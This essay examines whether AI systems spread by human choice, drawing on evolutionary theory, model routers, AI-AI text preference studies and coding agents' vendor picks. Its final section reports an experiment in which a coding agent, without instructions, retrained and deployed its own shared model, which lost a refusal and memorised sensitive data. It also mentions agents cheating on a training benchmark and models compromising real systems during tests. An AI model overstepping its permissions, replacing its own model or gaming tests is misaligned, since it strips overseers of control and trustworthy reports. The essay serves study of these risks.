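# How AI systems could spread without humans choosing them

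## What spreads, and what counts as a human choosing it

An AI system spreads when more copies of it run, when developers build new systems from it, or when its traits appear in other systems. So far, people have done most of this spreading by training models, buying access to them, downloading and altering them, and starting them on computers they pay for. As software takes over some of these steps, biologists and philosophers have begun to debate whether this spread is a kind of evolution and how much of it human preferences still explain.

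Suppose a company needs a model for its help desk. The head of customer support compares two on price and the quality of their answers, and signs a contract for one. Later the company runs a software agent, a language model with tools that plans a task and carries it out in steps. The agent needs another model to summarise old tickets, so it goes through a list of available models and calls one. In both cases, a model has gained work that a rival might have had. The head of support can say why the help-desk model won, but quite possibly nobody at the company knows which model summarised the tickets, though somebody set up the agent, supplied the list and agreed to pay the bill.

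Whether people chose the ticket model depends partly on what we mean by choosing and on what we think has spread, which is less obvious than it looks.

### The unit of copying

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Copying the file copies the model exactly and costs very little compared with training. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can therefore spread the training cost of a leading system over millions of running instances. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. The weights of a closed model stay on machines that its developer controls or trusts, so the model spreads only as more copies run on those machines.

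An agent includes a model, the written instructions it works from, and a scaffold, which is the software that supplies tools, memory and the ability to act. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists what can persist in such a system: prompts, memories, tools, code, policies, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model. Each of these can spread without the others. For example, a firm may keep the same scaffold for years while replacing the model inside it every few months.

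The smallest thing that can spread is a single trait, such as a tone of voice, a way of cheating on tests or the ability to read images. A trait can spread without anyone copying a file, because a developer can imitate what a rival's product does. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives an example from web browsers. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which it built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. That technology therefore spread even to people who used Edge instead of Chrome.

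Biologists have long known that whether a variant succeeds can depend on which unit is counted. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle suppresses the normal one inside the cell, but a fungus that carries only the abnormal particle dies. Selection therefore favors the abnormal particle among particles but works against it among whole fungi.

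In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that AI systems have no stake in their own survival. To support this, he quotes Eric Drexler, who holds that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems, and that one "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and vanish. This is a fair objection to treating an AI product like an animal, but selection can still act on parameters and training procedures, since these can do better or worse than their rivals.

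### Lewontin's three conditions

Most of the argument about AI evolution starts from a short list of conditions that Lewontin drew from Darwin. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited formulation. A population evolves by natural selection while three things hold:

1. Variation: its members differ in form, functioning or behaviour.
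2. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.
3. Differences in reproduction: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.

Lewontin's list applies widely, largely because it requires so little. Offspring may resemble their parents through genes, culture or anything else. The difference in reproduction may have any cause, and it doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. Likewise, an AI model can lose share to a rival whose copies multiply faster, even while its own copies increase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that Lewontin and later authors use "natural selection" for the whole cycle of variation, inheritance and reproduction, so the term also covers animals bred by people.

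Variation is the easiest condition to meet. Models differ in size, price, skill and manner, and one model behaves differently under different instructions. Most of this variation is deliberate, which the conditions allow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) separates three ways in which a population can change. In Darwinian change, each individual's behaviour stays fixed and only the mix of individuals shifts. In Lamarckian change, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In agent-directed change, individuals produce several variants of themselves, test them, keep the best and decide how long to keep searching. Lo and Zhao prove that, in their model, agent-directed change adapts fastest and Darwinian change slowest if learning works well enough.

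There are data on heredity. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, records which models descend from which, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranged the repository's 1.86 million models into family trees. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models that developers had fine-tuned (trained further on new data) from the same parent were more alike, on average, than parent and child. Siblings had drifted in the same directions, such as towards English-only use and more permissive licences. The study compared the descriptions attached to models, not the weights, so it measured the inheritance of labels more than of behaviour. Still, we would expect a shared drift if the changes had been made by many developers who wanted similar things.

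*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses the same records to trace the ability to handle images together with text. Of the 1,526 fine-tunes whose parents had this ability, 1,005 (65.9%) had it too, compared with 50 of the 22,928 fine-tunes from text-only parents (about 0.2%). This is strong heredity among models with recorded parents, but about 60% of the models with the ability have no recorded parent.

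Reproduction is also unequal in both datasets. In Laufer and colleagues' snapshot, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives. Eighteen were direct children, and only two of those had descendants of their own. In Cebrian's data, a single parent accounts for 28% of the fine-tunes that passed on the image trait.

A *lineage* is an AI system together with everything that people or machines have copied, retrained or designed from it. The definition is deliberately broad. Hendrycks argues that heredity doesn't require reproduction in the ordinary sense, because developers who train a model from scratch still reuse architectures and datasets that worked before, and because the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's frequency changes, requires only similarity between one round and the next. But Boudry and Friederich observe in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI developers borrow freely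 from one another, which tangles lines of descent, and sometimes replace a design wholesale. The more often this happens, the less a lineage defined this broadly explains. Fine-tuning on Hugging Face produces fairly clean family trees, but competition between closed models probably doesn't.

### Fitness

Hendrycks defines an AI system's *fitness* as the degree to which it propagates. A slightly narrower definition is more useful for comparing cases, namely how fast a kind of AI system gains copies or descendants relative to its rivals.

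Lo and Zhao give the idea a simple mathematical form. Each member of a lineage takes one of two actions, and a fraction f of them takes the first. The environment rewards the first action with probability p and otherwise the second. Members that took the rewarded action leave m offspring, and the rest leave none. The expected logarithmic growth of the lineage per generation is then

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

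which is highest when f equals p. Suppose the first action pays off 70% of the time and success brings two offspring. A lineage that splits 70 to 30 grows by about 8.6% in a typical generation. One that splits 90 to 10 shrinks by about 7%, although it has put more of its members on the likelier winner. A lineage staked wholly on the first action dies out the first time the second one pays.

The same lesson applies wherever copies make more copies. Growth multiplies, so the average number of offspring can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* compares an organism that leaves two offspring every year with one that leaves one and three in alternate years. Both average two a year, but over any two years the first line multiplies by four and the second by three.

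The same article describes an old complaint that if fitness just means the rate of reproduction, then "the fittest spread" means only that those which spread, spread. Many philosophers reply that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A glass can be fragile and never break, and an organism can be fit and die childless by bad luck. Whichever definition one adopts, the complaint is relevant to AI systems, because a figure for how fast a model gains copies doesn't explain why it gains them. The explanation is whatever made the figure high, which might be a low price, good answers, a default setting in someone's software or an ability to find unguarded servers.

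### The claim that fitness is only human preference

The *reduction claim* holds that AI fitness is just human preference, meaning that whenever a kind of AI system gains on its rivals, it does so because people wanted it or something it gave them.

This claim has much to support it. People build the models, pay for the computing power, and can delete the copies. Boudry and Friederich come closest to defending the claim, for AI to date. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. People decide which systems to develop, approve and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because breeders like them, and Boudry and Friederich argue that it adds nothing to say the dogs' genes manipulate the breeders. Such talk is useful mainly where no other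 intentional agent does the selecting.

On this view, the number of people doing the selecting doesn't matter much either. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless separate decisions by thousands of people, many of whom didn't realize what they were breeding. Similarly, a market of customers and hobbyists with clashing tastes still counts as human selection. Even a product that someone designs to be addictive serves a human purpose, which is profit.

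Boudry and Friederich do not extend the argument to every possible AI. They agree that systems that copied themselves without supervision would have escaped domestication, and grant that market competition can produce results that no competitor intended. Boudry disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about how near that escape is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) contrasts a breeder scenario, in which humans control standards and reproduction, with an ecosystem scenario, in which survival in an open environment determines which systems spread.

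The reduction claim becomes vague when applied to unintended results. If "human preference" covers everything that people could have prevented but didn't, no case could count against the claim, and it becomes as empty as "the fittest spread". To make the claim testable, its defender has to name a preference, say who held it, and show that it favoured this variant over its rivals.

### Four grades of human involvement

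Choosing an outcome differs from making a choice that allows it to happen. A gardener who grafts one rose and discards another has chosen which rose will grow. If the gardener leaves the gate open and a goat gets in, the gardener made that possible and could have prevented it, but did not select the goat. A rough test is to imagine that the people involved had preferred a rival to what spread. Their preference explains the outcome if the rival would then have spread instead, but if nothing would have changed, they only made the outcome possible.

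Applying the test to AI systems suggests a scale with four grades. This is a working scale for the cases that follow, not an established classification. Darwin's argument is a distant precedent. Boudry and Friederich recall that he led readers from deliberate breeding through "unconscious selection" to natural selection.

- *Case-by-case choice.* A person decides on this particular copy, purchase or deployment, as the head of support did.
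- *Delegated criterion.* People set a standard and a machine applies it to each case. The company might tell its agent to use the cheapest model that passes a certain test. Nobody picks the winner, but a different standard could have produced a different one.
- *Standing permission.* People give a system the access it needs to spread something, without deciding whether or what it should spread. The agent has a list of models and a budget, and no instruction about which to prefer.
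- *Unpermitted spread.* Nobody with authority over the machines has allowed the copying. Computer worms have spread this way for decades.

The grades are less tidy in practice. A delegated criterion reflects a preference only as accurately as someone has written that preference down. Lo and Zhao show that when the criterion is slightly wrong, a system that searches harder reaches the wrong behaviour faster, while its measured performance keeps improving. Unpermitted spread may still be wanted, as when a thief installs stolen weights on other people's servers. One event can also fall under different grades for different units. A developer may carefully choose a parent model for its coding skill and also get a habit that nobody chose or noticed.

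Because of complications like these, a grade on its own says too little about a case. Four questions fill in the rest.

1. What was copied: weights, running instances, a scaffold and its instructions, or a single trait?
2. Who or what decided that this variant would spread and not a rival?
3. Who set the standard by which it won, if there was a standard?
4. Who could have stopped it, and would they have known in time?

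The model that summarised the old tickets spread as running instances, and the agent decided to run them. Unless somebody had written a rule about price or quality, no person at the company set the standard for choosing a model. The standard came from whatever in the agent's training and instructions inclined it to pick that model from the list. Anyone who could revoke the agent's access could have stopped the spread, though probably nobody was looking.

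## Agents that pick which models do the work

In commercial software, a simpler program called a router usually makes the kind of choice that the ticket-summarising agent made, sending each request to one of several models. OpenAI brought a router to a mass audience in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower one that reasons through harder problems before answering, and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router took account of the type of conversation, its complexity, any need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals such as when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct.

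Fortune (2025) reported that many users took GPT-5 for a single model and didn't know it involved a router. The router failed for some hours on launch day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", in a message reproduced by Willison (2025). In December 2025 OpenAI withdrew the router from free accounts and the $5 subscription (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*). The router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months. But it had also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because they preferred quick answers to better ones, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of WIRED's reporting.

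In ChatGPT, a user's subscription now largely determines which model they get. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for October assign GPT-6 Sol to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and GPT-6 Luna to free accounts and the Go subscription. Routing has also spread among businesses, mostly because agents that run for hours produce large bills. *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (Goldman, 2026) reports claimed savings of up to 30%. Companies can tell a router how to weigh cost, speed and performance and which providers to trust, according to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026). In October 2026, the internet company Cloudflare released a router that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's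 success rate was ten points lower than that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

Most work still reaches a model without routing. The head of one routing company told Goldman that most firms use the most powerful model for everything. Cursor, which makes a popular code editor with built-in agents, found that about 60% of its developers stick to one model.

A model can also get work without a router. A lead agent may split a job into parts and start a subagent for each, and if the software allows it, the lead agent names the model that each subagent runs on. Version names have a similar effect. Developers can write their programs to ask for a named version of a model or for whatever is newest. OpenAI offers "chat-latest" for the second purpose, and The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model* records that GPT-5.5 Instant took over that name.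 Every program that asked for "chat-latest" then ran on the new model, although its owner had done nothing. People at OpenAI made that decision, once, on behalf of all those owners. (An agent that retrains and replaces its own model, the next case, leaves people with less of the decision.)

### One request, step by step

Cursor launched its router in July 2026. *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, by Cursor engineers O'Keefe and Volkov, describes how it works in unusual detail. Suppose a developer asks Cursor's agent to speed up a slow database query. The developer's employer has already picked one of three modes, which weight quality and cost differently. The router then works as follows.

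1. A predictor called Compass gives the request a complexity score between 0 and 1. Cursor trained it to predict whether the user will be satisfied, since people rarely ask for corrections after simple jobs.
2. If the score falls on the easy side of a threshold, the request goes to Grok, a cheap model from xAI.
3. If not, the router classifies the request by the part of the software it concerns, the kind of task and a few other features, and looks up how each model has done on similar work. In Cursor's data, Anthropic's Opus was strong on database queries and OpenAI's Sol on planning.
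4. A more expensive model becomes eligible only if the data give roughly 75% confidence that it does better than the cheap one.
5. From the eligible models, the router uses the mix that promises the largest gain while keeping the average cost within the mode's budget.

If the request goes to Opus, nobody has picked Opus for it. The developer wanted a faster query, the employer set a trade-off between quality and cost, and Cursor's engineers decided how to measure quality. The choice of model follows a delegated criterion, but human preferences still explain much of the result, because the same request could have gone to Grok if the budget were smaller.

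A router's measure of quality may favour a model for reasons that human preference doesn't explain. Cursor infers satisfaction from what the user does next. Moving on to another task counts strongly in the model's favour, and correcting the agent counts strongly against it. If two models made equally many mistakes, but one ended each job with a confident summary that discouraged people from checking, its users would move on more often and the router would send it more work. The developer wants sound code and the employer wants quality at a fair price, and neither wants reassurance. The reassuring model would gain work even if both disliked its summaries, as long as they never connected them with the router. In this example, human preference explains why there is a router and a budget, but not why this model beat its rival.

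The example is hypothetical. Cursor also tracks how much of an agent's code remains in use over time, which is a partial safeguard because it would expose mistakes that developers later found and removed.

Because the 75% rule requires evidence that a rival is better than the cheap model, the outcome depends on how much data there is as well as on which model is better. Suppose the cheap model satisfies users 85% of the time and a rival satisfies them 87% of the time. In a simple comparison based on 100 requests for each model, the rival needs an observed lead of about 3.4 points to reach 75% confidence, which happens only about four times in ten. With 10,000 requests each, a lead of about a third of a point is enough, and the rival almost always qualifies. A newly released model, or one that is good at rare kinds of work, may therefore lose to a worse one for lack of data. The engineers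 chose this rule, and it is a sensible way to control costs, but they may not know which models it excludes.

Cursor's ownership could also affect which models its router picks. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor in June 2026 to strengthen xAI (Bonifacic 2026, *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*) and completed the deal in August (Moon 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Administrators can block individual models, but Cursor lists Grok 4.5 as a required option for cheap requests. Cursor says it is neutral between models, and O'Keefe and Volkov attribute the use of Grok to its low price, which may well be the whole reason. If ownership did influence the router, Grok's gains would still come from a human preference, but it would be the owner's rather than the customer's.

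### Do models favour machine-written text?

Cursor's router compares models by their results. An agent that instead chooses from written descriptions, as the ticket-summarising agent might, can be influenced by their wording. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models choose differently when a machine has written the description.

The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write descriptions of the same items. They then gave each model pairs of descriptions of the same item, one by a human and one by a machine, and asked it to recommend a product to buy, a paper for a literature review or a film. They presented every pair in both orders. To check whether the machine-written texts were simply better, they also asked research assistants to choose, without telling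 them which texts were machine-written. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine-written text.

| | GPT-4's text, human choosers | GPT-4's text, model choosers | GPT-3.5's text, human choosers | GPT-3.5's text, model choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

For products, people mostly chose the human-written descriptions, while the models mostly chose the AI-written ones. The gap is much smaller for papers and films, and in one case there is none. The human data came from only 13 human assistants, with six for each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary.

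It is less clear what the models were responding to. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that nothing in the experiment told the models who had written a text, so they may not have been reacting to AI authorship as such. This matters more for whether to call the effect discrimination than for understanding what spreads, since a style that models choose more often becomes more common whatever the reason.

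Product order also had a large effect. Meta's Llama 3.1 chose whichever product came first 73% of the time. An agent choosing from a list of models might likewise favour the first one, and whoever wrote the list may not have thought about the order.

A narrower worry is that each model favours its own text, which would help a widely used model entrench itself. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for this in Laurito and colleagues' data, where the same five models wrote the machine text and made the choices. For each type of item, he subtracted how well each writer's text did with all choosers and how much each chooser favoured machine text in general. After this adjustment, models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The design would have detected a five-point advantage 97% of the time. The result suggests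 that the models mostly liked the same text, and all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also has a commercial interest in the answer because he sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but his calculation uses public data.

Other experiments do find self-preference, and sometimes it is strong. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had models screen résumés written by people or by models. The abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports a bias of 68% to 88% across major models, even with content quality controlled. Żatuchin's review of later work gives reasons to expect a weaker bias in general. In one experiment, rewriting both answers in a single style cut the effect by a third to a half. In another,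 when strong models judged checkable tasks, most of their self-preference was justified because their own answers were right. When Yang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of equally good answers, eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other.

There is better evidence for a modest preference for related models. Awuni and colleagues, whom Żatuchin also cites, found that judges gave models from their own family an extra 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own output. This could matter wherever one company's model grades several companies' models and the candidates' scores are close.

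A language model's preference for its own developer's prose probably matters less when the model only sorts requests. LiteLLM, a toolkit companies use to build their own routers, can use OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to judge how complex a request is. If the company has already fixed which model handles each level of complexity, any preference for OpenAI's prose has little effect on which model is chosen.

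If AI shopping assistants share a preference for machine-written text, AI systems can spread even when people make every decision to buy them. Sellers who notice that the assistants pick machine-written descriptions have a reason to pay for a model to write theirs, a cost Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". Each seller chooses to pay and can explain why, but the explanation is what a machine will select. The sellers' wish for customers is necessary for this spread, but it doesn't determine which kind of text they use. If the assistants had preferred human prose, the same sellers would have kept their own descriptions.

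### Which vendors coding agents choose

Coding agents can make choices that last much longer than a single request. If someone asks for an app that answers customers' questions, the agent may write calls to one company's model into the code, and everyone who uses the app will then increase the number of copies of that model running. The agent also installs and configures what it picks, so "The tool it picks is the tool that ships," according to Amplifying, a research group that studies these choices. Unless the user has named a vendor or set a rule, the agent has standing permission to choose.

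Amplifying's founders, Ong and Vikati (2026), gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tool, across four types of project and 20 categories of tool. They report in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* that the most common single result was a solution the agent wrote itself, without any vendor. It did this in 12 of the 20 categories. For instance, when asked to add switches for turning features on and off, it built them instead of recommending LaunchDarkly, a company that sells them.

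A larger test by the company Armature compared three agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Enterprise DNA reports that the test covered about 17,000 sessions on 75 code repositories, and that the agents could pick any library or service. They chose Stripe for nine out of ten payment tasks and the database company Neon for 66% of database tasks. But in more than half of cases, the agents chose different vendors for the same task.

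Different agents often chose different vendors for the same request, which is close to a direct test of whose preference decides the choice. The user's stated wishes did not determine the vendor in those cases, although some of the disagreement may be chance variation between sessions. Users who don't care which database they get have lost nothing, but their indifference can't explain why Neon gained and a rival did not.

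There are also reasons behind the agents' choices. According to Pinggy, they repeatedly passed over the email service Mailgun after reading that its free tier kept records for only one day, a reason any careful buyer might give. In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong attributes the choices to a mixture of training data, the project's existing setup, vendors' influence and the user's own settings. Vendors have noticed, and Armature itself sells services that help toolmakers get picked by agents, so its numbers call for some caution. Because these figures concern payments and databases rather than AI models, they show that an agent's habits can concentrate business on a few suppliers, but not which language models benefit.

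### Is this just ordinary delegation?

A defender of the reduction claim can reply that firms have long let purchasing staff, who also have biases, choose suppliers, and nobody concludes that the suppliers are spreading by themselves. If the results are bad, the firm changes its staff or its supplier. Similarly, a user who dislikes a router's choices can turn it off or switch to another service.

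Much of the evidence supports this reply. When ChatGPT's router failed in August 2025, people noticed the worse answers within a day. When the router sent free users to slower models than they liked, they used ChatGPT less and OpenAI withdrew the router, so customers changed the outcome without knowing much about how the routing worked. Cursor tests its routing on live traffic and compares satisfaction and cost. A bias that made answers plainly worse or more expensive would probably not last long in any of these products.

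A firm that delegates purchasing to staff can still see what they bought, but whether customers can see which model a router picked varies by product. Cursor hides the name of the chosen model by default and recommends keeping it hidden, so that people judge results "on their own merit rather than by model name". This is a fair point, since brand names sway people, but hiding the name leaves a dissatisfied developer unable to tell which model produced the bad result. A customer complained in the forum thread *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?* that the automatic setting was "essentially a black box". Another, in *Show which model handled each step when using Auto mode*, asked for labels on subagents as well, because they may run on different models and the main conversation doesn't show which.

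Other companies reveal more. GitHub lets users of its coding assistant Copilot hover over a response to see which model wrote it. Administrators' usage reports put all automatically routed work under the single label "Auto" until March 2026, but now name the actual models, according to GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now resolve auto model selection to actual models* (2026). TrueFoundry, which sells routing software, counts every routing decision and lets operators trace a particular request. Individual selections can therefore be made visible easily, and the companies that sell and buy the routers decide whether anyone sees them.

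Even full records wouldn't let customers correct every bias, because a user normally sees only one model's answer. OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, calls a task "intelligence-saturated" when a newer, stronger model does it no better, and its chief operating officer told Goldman that many tasks are already like this. If two models do such a task equally well at the same price, nobody will complain about either, and a slight bias in the router can decide which one gets all the work. Cursor handles hundreds of millions of requests a week. At 200 million, a bias that shifted 1% of them to one model would give it two million extra requests a week without making any customer worse off.

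Feedback can also strengthen a bias. In the example of the reassuring model, the router learns from customers' behaviour to send that model more work, and more data would only increase the router's confidence in that choice.

Switching provider helps when agents differ, as Armature's three did in their choice of vendors, but it helps much less when most models share a bias. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, who derived rules for which web page features Gemini, GPT and Claude each favoured and found that 79% to 84% of the rules were common to all three. A shopper who switches assistants may keep most of the same bias, and a seller who paid to have a model write the product description has no reason to stop.

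## A coding agent that retrained and replaced its own model

Routers and coding agents usually choose among models that people have made, but an agent with access to the right tools can also make a new one. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* described experiments in which a coding agent had to fix an application that gave wrong answers. Nobody had told the agent to train or replace a model, but it retrained the one behind the application and put the new version into service. Because the agent ran on the same model, later instances of the agent ran on the new version too.

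Irregular, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, calls this *agentic self-modification*, meaning that an agent changes the model in service without explicit instructions to train it, update its weights or deploy a new one. Other researchers deliberately build systems that change themselves. *SIA-W* presents an agent framework that improves its own scaffold and then adjusts its model's weights using feedback from the task. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model edits its weights directly, without training, in sessions set up for that purpose. The stated aim of Irregular's task, by contrast, was only to get the application working.

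### The kelp experiment

Some companies run open-weight models on their own servers to save money or to keep data private, and they may use one capable model for several jobs. Irregular built a small version of such a system. One instance of the model powered the coding agent. Another powered an application that turned plain requests into queries in a made-up language called kelp. For a request to subtract 1.09 from each rating and put the result in a new column, the correct output was:

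`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

Both instances loaded their weights from the same saved copy. The application initially scored 0% on a set of kelp queries that Irregular had kept aside for testing, as expected for an invented language. This meant any improvement had to come from something the agent did.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect output and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent had the application's code and some local tests, as well as the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model. It could have changed the software around the model, for instance by adding a description of kelp to every request. Instead, it traced the wrong answers to the shared model, fine-tuned it and replaced the original with the new version in both roles.

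Fine-tuning is a reasonable way to teach a model a new language, but it also affects other applications that share the model. Suppose a company also uses the model to answer customers' emails. After the repair, the email service runs on a model that nobody has tested on emails, and the people in charge of the service may not know that the model has changed.

### When agents retrain

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular's summary reports no rates for these findings, so they show which conditions encourage retraining but not how often to expect it in an ordinary company.

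Agents propose retraining more reliably than they complete it, which isn't surprising given the steps involved. The agent has to find or write good examples, run the training, check the result and get the new weights onto the server, and a mistake at any step can spoil the update. The PostTrainBench benchmark measures how well agents do the training. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* reports that the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score of a set of small models from 7.5% to 23.2%. Human teams had raised the same models to 51.1%. Agents were improving quickly, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached only 9.9% in September 2025, and all these models are now old.

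The average probably understates what agents can do on a task like writing kelp. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* highlights a PostTrainBench result in which an agent trained Google's small Gemma model to make function calls (precisely formatted commands to other software). The agent's version scored 89%, compared with 67% for the official version. Writing kelp is similarly narrow and easy to check. But some agents on PostTrainBench also cheated, for example by training on the test questions. An agent that did this while maintaining a real application could report a high score and leave users with a model that still got their queries wrong.

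Irregular designed the setting to find out whether an agent would retrain its model, so it gave the agent access to everything it needed. Many real agents lack that access. For example, an agent that calls a closed model over the internet can't get at the weights. Irregular also has a commercial interest in the subject, because findings like this help create demand for its cybersecurity evaluations. It has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. None of this makes the result wrong, but the result is better evidence that agents can replace their own models than that they commonly do.

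### Memorised secrets and a lost refusal

Irregular also ran a demonstration in which the updated model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the original source. This is a particular danger when an agent picks its own training examples, because the most convenient examples may be real records. If a customer's details get into the weights, deleting the original record doesn't remove them. The details also become available to every service that uses the model, including those that never had permission to read the record.

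In another demonstration, the training caused the model to stop refusing something it had learned to refuse. This can happen without the agent aiming for it. Schneier (2026), in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, quotes a study of models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics or code. Several open-weight models became more willing to help with harmful requests afterwards, even though the training material was harmless. Adding a small amount of safety material to the training prevented this. A developer who knows about the problem can avoid it fairly easily, but an agent whose only instruction is to fix kelp queries has little reason to try.

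These demonstrations show that both side effects can happen, which is different from showing that they usually do. They are still important for the question of what spreads, because the shared model passes them on to every service and coding agent that runs on it. (Training data can also carry traits that are much harder to spot, as happens in distillation.)

### How two permissions produced a successor

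Irregular argues that training a model and deploying one may each be legitimate engineering work, but that the combination can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. A company can safely let an agent train models if nobody uses the results until someone has examined them, and it can safely let an agent deploy software if people have already checked everything the agent is able to deploy. An agent with both permissions can train a new model and put it into service without either check.

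Accountants guard against a similar problem by having one clerk approve suppliers and another pay them. A clerk with both permissions could invent a supplier and pay it without an accomplice, even though each permission is normal on its own.

A company could give an agent access to both training and deployment without anyone making an obviously bad decision. One team might give the agent training tools so that it can run experiments, and months later another team might let it deploy so that it can ship small repairs. The kelp experiment shows what an agent may do once it has this access, but it doesn't show permissions building up in this way, because Irregular granted all the access itself.

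On the scale of human involvement, the replacement falls under standing permission. People gave the agent its access, but did not decide whether to replace the model or what the new one should be like. If the company had required a person to approve every new model and the agent had bypassed that rule, the replacement would count as unpermitted spread.

It is less obvious that the agent reproduced. It created a descendant of its model, but the new model replaced the old one, so the number of running copies may not have risen. Boudry and Friederich's remark that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 fits this case less well, because Irregular's agent did produce its own model's successor, though without any competition in the wild.

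One could also object that the agent didn't replace itself. Gorbachev notes in *Compound Agents Agenda* that most of an AI system's capabilities lie in its weights, but that it is far from clear what an agent's "self" consists of. Retraining the model need not change the agent's tools or written instructions. If those make it the same agent, it stayed and got a new model. Either way, new weights replaced the old ones without a person selecting them.

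Anyone who controlled the agent's access could have prevented the replacement, but they might not have known there was anything to prevent. When ChatGPT's router failed, users noticed worse answers within a day. But a successful kelp repair stops the complaints, so people have less reason to look at what the agent did. People can also be wrong about what an agent can reach. Martin reports that a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular left test machines open to the internet, although the models on them had been told they had no internet access. Models compromised real systems during those tests.

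### Did the agent just do its job?

Someone who holds the reduction claim can explain the same experiment in ordinary terms. The operator wanted correct kelp queries, the model couldn't write them, and the agent used a standard method to teach it. A human engineer might be thanked for doing the same. The agent was told what result to produce but not how, so it is odd to complain that nobody chose the method.

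I find the effect of an easy fix in the application's code to be good evidence for this reading.

When the application contained a simpler bug, the agents in the experiment tended to fix that instead of retraining the model, as an agent trying to finish a job would. A simpler bug would give an agent little reason to stop if its goal were to change its own model. A further test would be to run the agent and the application on different models. If agents retrained the application's model just as often when it wasn't their own, the self-modification would be a side effect of how the company had arranged its servers.

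The operator's wishes also explain some of the successor's traits. If the operator had wanted queries in another language, the agent would presumably have trained the model on that language instead. The successor's skill at kelp is therefore a case of delegated criterion, because the operator set the standard and the agent applied it.

The same reasoning fails for the lost refusal. If the operator had cared a great deal about that refusal but hadn't thought to mention it in a request about kelp, the agent would still have had the same instructions, tools and tests. The same model could have gone into service, so the operator's preference would have made no difference. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a gene becomes common because it sits near a useful one on the chromosome. The loss of the refusal spread in much the same way, because it came with a skill that somebody wanted.

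The operator arguably accepted such risks by giving the agent so much access. That may make the operator responsible, but it doesn't explain why the successor was a model that no longer refused. A model that could write kelp and still refuse would have served the operator at least as well.

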